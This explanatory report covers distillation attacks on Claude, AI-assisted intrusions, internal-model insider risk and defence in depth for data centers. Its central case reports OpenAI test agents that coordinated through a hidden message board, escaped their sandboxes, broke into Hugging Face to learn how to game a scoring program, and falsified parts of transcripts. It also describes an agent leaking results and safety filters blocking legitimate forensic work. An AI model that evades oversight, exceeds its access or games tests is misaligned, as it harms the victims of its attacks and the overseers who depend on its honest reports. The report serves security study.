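In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts and open a new account whenever Anthropic bans one.

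In a June letter to US senators and White House officials, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts since April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. By September Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
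|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The June and September counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, and the September count is five times as large. Either the traffic rose steeply during the summer or Anthropic later attributed more of it to Alibaba. The counts also don't show how much any student model improved, but Anthropic says it achieved significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

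Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly went further and passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi model, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If this is true, Moonshot got free training questions from real users, who did not know that a foreign company was receiving their data.

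Anthropic also argues that unauthorised distillation is dangerous because the student model gains Claude's abilities without its safeguards. A company that trained a model this way would have to add its own safeguards, and it might not do so.

### The accused companies' replies and the evidence

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba did not answer questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that the six companies the US agencies named in September did not immediately respond.

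China's government has denied the claims. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the ministry said the accusations against Moonshot lacked any evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed out that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, which suggests there is little time to copy them. That argument is weaker if Anthropic's account of MiniMax is right. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

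Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that distillation is common in the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back China's progress. SenseTime has an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic later accused it of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude to train its models.

Anthropic also has interests here, since it competes with these companies and openly supports US limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. Outsiders can't check this without the underlying records.

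Others have made the same general accusation. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that Chinese companies were reaching its models through third-party services and resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The three US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

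The agencies' advisory has at least one error in its dates. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, months after R1. Later versions of V3 might explain why Sonnet 4.5 is listed, but the dates can't all be right. The error doesn't refute the broader accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

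Critics also accuse American developers of a double standard. Computer Weekly notes that many people have accused the same companies of training on other people's work without permission. US technology companies disagree about distillation, according to Caixin Global (2026).

### Telling copying from ordinary use

A request sent for distillation can look exactly like an ordinary one. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many honest customers might also write. The prompt becomes suspicious when slightly different versions of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts that seem to act together.

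Counting requests from each account catches only some campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign allegedly sent nearly 3 million requests a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Moonshot's almost 300,000 forwarded requests came through a network of 5,380 accounts over ten days, which is fewer than six per account per day. Some accounts were probably much busier than these averages, but a limit of 500 requests a day might have stopped Alibaba's accounts without affecting most of Moonshot's. Many of Moonshot's requests also came from people doing real work, so their content would not have looked unusual either.

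To detect distillation, developers look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical patterns of use or activity that starts and stops together. These signs can mislead, since an insurance company that uses one template to summarise thousands of claims also sends very repetitive requests. Resellers make the problem worse by mixing traffic from different customers. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that combined distillation with unrelated requests, so banning such a network also cuts off people not involved in distillation.

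Some copying is invisible to the model's developer. If a reseller saves its customers' conversations and sells them to an AI company, as Anthropic says happened with SenseTime, the developer sees only the original customers' requests.

### What the gateway can filter, log and limit

Many of these defences fit naturally in the AI gateway, which receives customers' requests and passes them to the servers. The gateway can filter requests and answers, usually with classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to recognise certain kinds of misuse. A good filter can push an attacker towards a less careful company. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on its Fable model led Zhipu to give up trying to copy the model's hacking abilities. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection.

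Attackers also test filters in an organised way. Anthropic describes a company that sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would get past Anthropic's protections. The great majority failed, but the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign. A gateway that tracks rejections across related accounts can detect a long series of them and suspend all the accounts, but one that only blocks individual requests would miss the pattern.

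A filter also can check only the text of a request, not the purpose behind it. A scientist studying a toxin to make a painkiller may ask the same questions as one trying to make a weapon. Anthropic concluded from such cases that classifiers alone are not enough, and that the most sensitive biological abilities should be available only to users it has checked.

Logs let a developer connect accounts and investigate after an attack, but they also collect secrets. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded requests that included working passwords for a Russian government database and camera records of one person's movements in the Chinese city of Chengdu. Anyone who broke into a gateway's logs could find similar material. Keeping logs for less time reduces that risk but makes slow campaigns harder to detect.

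Anthropic says opportunistic criminals use prompt injection against LiteLLM, a gateway software package. Attackers have also compromised LiteLLM through PyPI.

Usage limits work best if they account for how a customer behaves. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company's. Anthropic requires some suspicious customers to prove their identity. It also gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. The summaries also make it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer.

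The agencies also want AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to share information, because a distiller can spread its requests across several companies so that none notices anything odd. Their most contentious recommendation is that developers subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then receive worse answers without knowing it. The agencies say distillers already check answer quality to detect such measures, but most ordinary customers have no means of doing so.

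## What changes when AI agents attack, or hold the access?

AI agents can now do much of the work of breaking into a network, so an attacker needs less money and skill. Companies also give agents accounts, keys and passwords, and an agent that misuses them can act faster than staff can review its actions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing misused their access inside the company and then broke into another company.

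### Intrusions that need less skill

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how far a model can get through a cyberattack by itself. One test uses a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to do this. In results published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16 and never completed all 32.

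Completion rates on long chains of steps can jump from one model to the next even if the newer model is only slightly better at each step. If an agent had to succeed at all 32 steps in a chain and had a 96 percent chance at each, it would finish 27 percent of its attempts. At 99 percent per step, it would finish 72 percent.

The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. A clumsy attack that a real security team would have stopped in the first hour could still receive a full score. The results apply best to small, poorly defended companies where the attacker already has a foothold.

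In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people made only four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic published no technical traces that would let outsiders verify this account.

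If people do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations. Thapa and colleagues expect cheaper attacks to bring in new attackers too, and faster attacks to leave defenders less time to respond.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI began a large test of its models' hacking ability. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents lacked some of the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products because OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do.

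The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they left messages for one another in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They also used previously unknown flaws in that service to get online.

At OpenAI's invitation, two employees of METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

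On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet, and shared them. The next day, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from a single compromised process to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. In all, they ran code on 41 of the production systems that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system.

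### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, according to the company's account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. The agents had also read a paper about the test and inferred from it that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had never built that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

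The investigators' explanation is better supported, because Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents did on its systems. It also fits the numbers in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent with an impossible task and a very large computing allowance could succeed only by cheating, and it had plenty of time to look for a way to do so.

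Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on anyway. One agent stopped because of such doubts, then resumed after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another agent.

The independent investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though they say the agents were often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI responded. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, including the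 cost of experiments, and few companies could afford to investigate their own agents so closely.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intruders on its own, and disclosed the incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

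By then the agents had begun attacking OpenAI's internal network. On 19 July a monitoring tool reported unusual use of credentials there, and the company discovered that agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. While cleaning up, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its systems were breached. OpenAI made the connection because its own systems were attacked, not because an alarm had alerted it to the attack on Hugging Face.

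Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents crashed the shared service by overloading it. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the agents' access, repaired the flaws it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had a new message board.

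OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The people deciding whether to restart the tests lacked information that others in the company had. That is an ordinary communication failure, and better sandboxes would not have fixed it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the tests, rebuilt the affected systems, and locked away the weights of the unreleased model that had done most of the damage. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also had to look for what the agents had left behind, because on 19 July agents running a different model had found keys and code that earlier agents had stored in the shared service, and had used them to become administrators again. A company can end a dismissed employee's access by closing their accounts, but any agent that finds stored keys like these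 can use them.

Many tests had used a shared credential to fetch software. This was convenient, but a thief or a misbehaving agent could use it to get the same access as every other test, and it did not show which agent had made a request. OpenAI removed it from new research jobs after the July outage. The company now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one flaw should no longer be enough for the code to escape.

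The company has also extended its monitoring. Other AI models now read the reasoning that its more capable models write out as they work, during all training and testing in which those models can use tools. After a severe alert, the staff on duty are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been fast enough to interrupt a 13-hour break-in, but agents can do a lot in 30 minutes. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the intruders took over four and a half days, or about 80 every half hour. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut agents down automatically. False alarms would then disrupt more work, since nobody would check them before the work stopped.

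OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company used lessons from this incident to improve that monitoring, which may do worse against new kinds of behaviour. Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues assessed agent transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use.

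In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Even if that reduction applied evenly, 700 attackers would become seven, and it took only one agent to find and share the credentials that the others used.

### Other agents that got out

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to the news agency Anadolu. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The two companies' incidents had different immediate causes, but in both, a test meant to stay inside a closed environment reached organisations that had no part in it.

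An agent can ignore its limits without breaking into another company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its test results private but got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model and later returned it to internal use with stronger safeguards. The company appears to have disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, so outsiders can't tell from the public record how common such cases are.

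### How internal models strengthen a human insider

The agents in these cases acted without anyone telling them to. A disloyal employee could also direct an agent on purpose, and would have better tools than an outsider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies usually run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic, for example, was using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April.

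Some researchers also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters. These versions are useful for measuring what a model can do, but they also help with requests the public version would refuse. An employee with no hacking experience could ask one to look for a way into a restricted system.

An internal model may already have access that an employee lacks. Delaney and colleagues note that companies connect internal models to training systems, security controls, private code and sometimes the weights themselves. Suppose a company lets an agent repair failed training jobs and gives it permission to read checkpoints. An engineer who can't open those checkpoints might be able to get the agent to copy one. The access log would attribute the copy to the repair agent, which reads checkpoints every day, so the copy could look routine. To catch this, the company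 has to record who gave the agent its instructions, and check that person's permissions as well as the agent's.

Internal models also give insiders more to steal or damage. A stolen copy of an unreleased model is worth more than a copy of a released one, though Delaney and colleagues think it is probably no easier to obtain. Sabotage can be harder to notice than theft. Developers increasingly use today's models to write code and produce training data for the next ones, so someone who secretly altered an internal model could affect its successors too.

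Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies judge these risks by means, motive and opportunity. The argument that a model lacks the means to do harm weakens with each new generation of models. Limits on opportunity, such as narrow permissions and monitoring, last longer if people regularly try to defeat them. But very capable models may find gaps in those controls, so Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run. Researchers have no reliable way to measure a model's motives, partly because models sometimes behave well only when they appear to be observed.

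A more immediate proposal is for companies to count how many people can use each internal model, including the unfiltered versions, and to report how often their monitors catch known bad behaviour and how often they raise false alarms. Companies would send the details about insiders to regulators in confidence, since a published list of controls would also help someone trying to get around them. Anthropic has acknowledged in a risk report that its protections do not yet cover the most sophisticated insiders.

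### AI in defence

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts, then used AI agents to go through the attackers' 17,600 recorded actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the review took hours instead of the usual days. That estimate is the company's own, but a person who spent one minute on each action would need more than seven 40-hour weeks.

Hugging Face's first attempt at the analysis failed because the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked its requests. The requests contained the attackers' commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and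 ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the evidence from leaving the company. SC Media quotes Hugging Face's advice to others to choose and check such a model before an attack.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that governments should not ban open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under a term for models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Attackers and defenders can download the same open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor how either uses it.

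Hugging Face's experience is strong evidence that filters can obstruct honest investigators, but weaker evidence that open models are the only answer. A commercial provider could check the identity of security teams and give them a version of its model with fewer restrictions. The provider would have to approve each team before an emergency, and this would not help a team that can't send its evidence to another company.

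AI can also find flaws before attackers use them. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The OpenAI incident had a similar benefit by accident. The company told JFrog, which makes the shared service, about the flaws that OpenAI's agents had exploited, and helped it test the repairs.

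### Does attack or defence gain more?

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own source code and test their systems before release, while an outside attacker often can't do either. Fixing a flaw also protects against every attacker who would have used it. An AI developer can add to these advantages by giving defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to a small group of security partners.

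Finding a flaw helps defenders only once operators install the fix, and AI speeds up finding flaws far more than installing fixes. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, so the operator has to update all of them. A cloud company can update its own software within hours, but a fix for a server's management controller has to go through each server maker first, and a chiller may never get one. AI-assisted attackers therefore probably gain most against a data center's firmware and operational technology, where updates are slowest.

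The Hugging Face case supports both sides. The agents found unknown flaws in well-maintained systems and exploited them within days, but they ran on an unreleased model with more computing power than OpenAI sells to customers. Most attackers don't yet have either. Their target used AI to detect them and then removed them, but only after they had copied private data. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable ability soon and thinks criminals will build groups of agents deliberately. It has an obvious reason to present its own failure as a sign of where the industry is heading, but the forecast is plausible given how fast the simulated-network results improved.

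For now, attackers therefore seem to gain more from AI agents than defenders do, especially against organisations that update slowly or have no AI tools of their own. Defenders could catch up where companies use agents to continuously search their systems for flaws and can install fixes almost as fast as the agents find them. Narrow permissions and human approval limit the damage from both misbehaving agents and prompt injection, but they also slow agents somewhat, and speed is the main reason companies use them.

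## How does a failure in one layer defeat the others?

No single protection in the AI technology stack is reliable enough on its own, so operators layer several. This approach, called defence in depth, works well only when the protections fail for different reasons.

### What another barrier is worth

Suppose a thief has to get past three barriers, and each lets 10 percent of attempts through. If the barriers fail independently, the thief gets past all three in 0.1 percent of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

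If there is also a 2 percent chance of one event that opens all three barriers, such as the theft of an administrator account that controls the logins, the network rules and the alarms, the thief's chance rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 percent, 21 times as high. Adding a fourth barrier controlled by the same account would only cut it to 2.01 percent. Halving the chance of the account being stolen would cut it to 1.1 percent, so the operator should secure the account first.

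RAND asks for eight independent layers at SL5. Eight barriers that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in 100 million attempts if they were independent, but in 2 percent of attempts if one account controlled them all. Even so, three barriers with a shared weakness are much better than one such barrier alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues for layering AI safety techniques because no single technique is dependable enough.

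The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says defence in depth requires each level to be effective independently of the others. Gregoire points out in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that physical security rarely meets that standard. Fences, walls and locked doors detect or delay an intruder, but they all depend on somebody responding. If the guards never get the alarm, extra doors only delay the intruder.

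### How often spares fail together

US nuclear plants have some of the best data on common-cause failures. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) compares estimates from records that go back to 1980. In groups of two similar components, between 1.75 and 4.7 percent of failure events disabled both. In groups of three, between 0.6 and 2.6 percent disabled all three.

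Even those small percentages make joint failures much more likely. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, the pumps would fail together once in a million attempts. If 2 percent of failure events disable both pumps, they fail together about once in 25,000 attempts.

These figures depend on engineers' judgements about which failures had a shared cause, and on statistical adjustments between groups of different sizes. They also describe pumps, valves and generators that failed by accident. An attacker looks for shared causes to exploit, so the figures are a poor guide to how often sabotage would succeed.

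Buying different products for the same job adds less protection than one might expect, because the products can fail together. In one experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with AI, in which five coding agents running a total of 23 models wrote 48 versions in three programming languages. Many of these versions also failed together. A company that uses similar models to write its code, test it and watch for attacks may therefore believe it has three separate protections when all three could fail at once.

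### What the layers of an AI data center share

| Shared dependency | What relies on it | Event that defeats several protections |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Logins, door badges, encryption keys, access to logs | Theft of one administrator account |
| Remote management | Servers, their boot settings and firmware | Control of the management network |
| Vendor | Equipment at both the main and backup sites | A malicious or faulty update |
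| Power | Servers, pumps, cameras and door locks | A fire in the battery room |
| Cloud region | A service, its backups and the tools for moving it | Failure of the region's control software |

A shared identity system can cause sites thousands of kilometres apart to fail together. On 12 June 2025 a programming error stopped the Google Cloud system that authorises customers' requests. A database that copies itself around the world spread the problem, disrupting more than 70 services in over 40 regions for seven hours, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Customers who had paid for a second region as a backup still depended on the same authorisation system.

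A shared vendor can link companies that have no other connection. In September 2025 an attack on check-in software from Collins Aerospace delayed flights at Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and Dublin. Lithuania's state security service, VSD, cites the case in *Cyberattacks are increasing in scale and becoming more destructive* and considers it almost certain that large attacks become more likely when many organisations in a sector choose the same suppliers.

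Sometimes a safeguard itself causes failures in several layers. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) reports that major data center fires have gradually become more frequent, and that the lithium-ion batteries in backup power supplies clearly contribute. It adds that rapid construction of new sites may explain part of the increase.

One remedy is to keep the emergency system separate from the system it protects. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes the safety system of ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN near Geneva, which can shut down equipment without help from the computers that normally run it. A data center could do the same with a simple thermal switch that cuts power to an overheating rack, whatever the cooling software or the servers' management controllers report.

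### Attacks that cross from one layer to another

The TEE.fail attack showed that confidential computing can fail against someone with physical access to a server. Operators therefore can't count on its encryption as a second barrier if the guards fail to keep an attacker out.

An intruder who gets from the office network to the cooling controls may also find a way back to the servers. Bloomberg Government lists cooling, access control and fire suppression among the building systems that operators overlook. A hacker who can unlock doors can let an accomplice in to take a disk or plant a device, despite thick walls and careful network security.

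Thapa and colleagues warn that shared AI models, data and automation can also carry a failure between systems that have no physical connection, so engineers who map only cables and pipes would miss these routes.

### Spying that helps aim missiles

In February 2026 Ukrainian officials said that Russian hackers were breaking into energy companies' networks mainly to gather intelligence for missile strikes. According to The Record's *Ukraine says cyberattacks on energy grid now used to guide missile strikes* (2026), Natalia Tkachuk, who heads cyber security at Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, said that intrusions before an attack help Russia calibrate the strike. After an attack, hackers with undetected access to the network can find out which equipment was destroyed, how fast repairs are going and where the replacement parts come from.

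Oleksandr Potii, the head of Ukraine's communications security service, said the hackers map sites and track repair crews. He also said major cyber incidents had become less common but the threat had not diminished. A utility that judged its security by the number of blackouts hackers caused could therefore think its security was improving while hackers were stealing information that helped Russia choose targets.

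These claims come from officials of a country at war, who did not identify a particular strike guided by stolen data. Security researchers, including analysts at Google, have independently seen the Russian group Sandworm move from destruction towards intelligence gathering. Their observations support the claim about spying more than the claim that stolen data was used to aim strikes.

Hackers still attempt destructive attacks outside Ukraine. In December 2025 Poland stopped a coordinated attack on its electricity and heat suppliers that could have left half a million people without heating, according to VSD. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said there were many reasons to suspect groups linked to Russian services. A possible reason for the difference is that Russia can use missiles in Ukraine but would risk war with NATO if it fired them at Poland.

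No public evidence links a network intrusion to the strikes on data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine or Russia. Information stolen from a network could still help an attacker plan such a strike, since a maintenance plan shows which chillers have no spare and a purchase order shows which transformer would take a year to replace. Operators often treat these documents as less sensitive than customer data. Customers also need status pages to see which zone has failed so they can move, but an attacker can use the same pages to check whether a strike worked.

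### More copies, or fewer?

Keeping more copies of a model's weights makes it less likely that a fire will destroy them all, but more likely that a thief will get one. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of theft and a 5 percent chance of destruction, all independent, then going from one copy to two cuts the chance of losing every copy from 5 percent to 0.25 percent and raises the chance of at least one theft from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

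| Copies | Chance that someone steals at least one | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | about 2% | 0.25% |
| 3 | about 3% | 0.0125% |

The second copy of the model cuts the chance of losing every copy by 4.75 percentage points and adds about one point to the chance of theft, so it is worth having unless a theft would do almost five times as much harm as losing the model. The third copy adds about the same risk of theft but cuts the chance of loss by only 0.24 points, so it is worth having only if losing the model would do more than four times as much harm as a theft.

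In practice, copies share risks. If there were also a 1 percent chance of a single attack destroying all three, the chance of total loss would rise from 0.0125 percent to about 1 percent, or about 80 times as high. AWS customers in Bahrain faced this kind of risk when the war disabled a whole region. Accidents can do the same on a smaller scale. When a data center of the French company OVHcloud burned in 2021, some customers also lost their backups, which were stored in the same building (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026, *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*).

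A thief needs only one copy and will choose the easiest to steal. If three well-guarded copies each had a 1 percent chance of theft, the overall chance would be about 3 percent. If one of them were instead at a poorly guarded backup site with a 10 percent chance of theft, the overall chance would be almost 12 percent. If all three were well guarded but shared an administrator account with a 2 percent chance of theft, the overall chance would be about 5 percent.

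Encryption can ease the conflict for backups. The developer can store several encrypted copies and split the key into three parts, any two of which are enough to rebuild it. If each part has the same 1 percent chance of theft and 5 percent chance of destruction, there is a 0.03 percent chance that a thief gets the key and about a 0.7 percent chance that the developer loses it. Both are lower than for a single key. But the benefit depends on different people guarding the parts, and splitting the key doesn't protect the servers that run the model, which need the weights in usable form.

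### Other protections that conflict

**Patching and uptime.** Installing a security fix usually means restarting something. Thapa and colleagues note that researchers often assume they can test defences offline, while infrastructure operators have to keep their systems running and have only short periods for testing. A restart that idled 20,000 accelerators for an hour, at $3 each, would cost $60,000, which is little compared with the cost of a large training run. Managers may worry more that the cluster won't restart properly. They can update a few machines first, but the rest remain open to attack until they are updated too.

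**Monitoring and privacy.** A monitoring program needs broad access to detect intruders, and anyone who takes it over gets that access. In the LiteLLM case, attackers got in through a security scanner. Security software can also cause serious damage without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Monitoring also exposes customers' questions and employees' messages to more people. An operator can limit both problems by letting monitoring programs read but not change systems, and by requiring a second person's approval to open private records.

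Isolation can slow research, because researchers on a disconnected network can't quickly download a tool or ask a supplier's engineer to log in and fix a fault. Sakharov draws a more hopeful comparison with CERN's particle collider, where reliable protection lets physicists run the machine at higher energies than they could otherwise risk. A well-isolated laboratory might similarly let researchers test models too dangerous to run on an ordinary network. The comparison has limits, because particle beams don't adapt to defences and AI companies compete on speed. Engineers can misjudge even hazards that follow known physical laws. In 2008 an electrical fault at the collider released much more helium than was judged credible in an earlier risk analysis.

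### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a software fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted thousands of companies for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) details how the fault spread.

The fault was in the system that maintains the internet address records of the DynamoDB database service. Programs use these records to find DynamoDB's servers. AWS ran three copies of the updating program, each in a different availability zone, so that updates would continue if one zone failed. All three copies had the same hidden flaw and changed the same records.

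One copy checked that its list of addresses was current and then fell far behind. A second copy installed a newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new list with its old one, which the second copy then deleted. This left DynamoDB's main address record empty, and engineers had to repair it by hand because none of the three copies could.

Engineers restored the records in a little over two and a half hours, but the wider disruption lasted almost 12 more hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relies on DynamoDB and no longer had an accurate record of which servers were available. When DynamoDB came back, this system had so many servers to re-register at once that the registrations expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually slowed the incoming work and restarted some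 of the machines.

New servers then started without working connections because their network settings were stuck in a backlog. Automatic health checks wrongly flagged healthy equipment as broken and removed it from service, which left some customers with too little capacity. Engineers switched off part of this safety mechanism because it was making the outage worse.

Some effects reached other regions. Some customers there could not sign in to AWS's control console, and some users of its Redshift database service in every region could not run queries because Redshift checked their identity in Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned but still locked customers out, because its designers had prepared for the account-checking system to stop responding but not for it to return wrong answers.

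Servers that were already running stayed healthy. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. As in the Gulf and Kyiv, capacity already running elsewhere was more useful than a plan to start some during the emergency.

### From one region to the wider economy

The outage affected the messaging service Signal, the payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and many others. AWS had 38 percent of the cloud infrastructure market, according to the research firm Gartner, as CBS News reported. AWS also lists major incidents in Northern Virginia for 2020, 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

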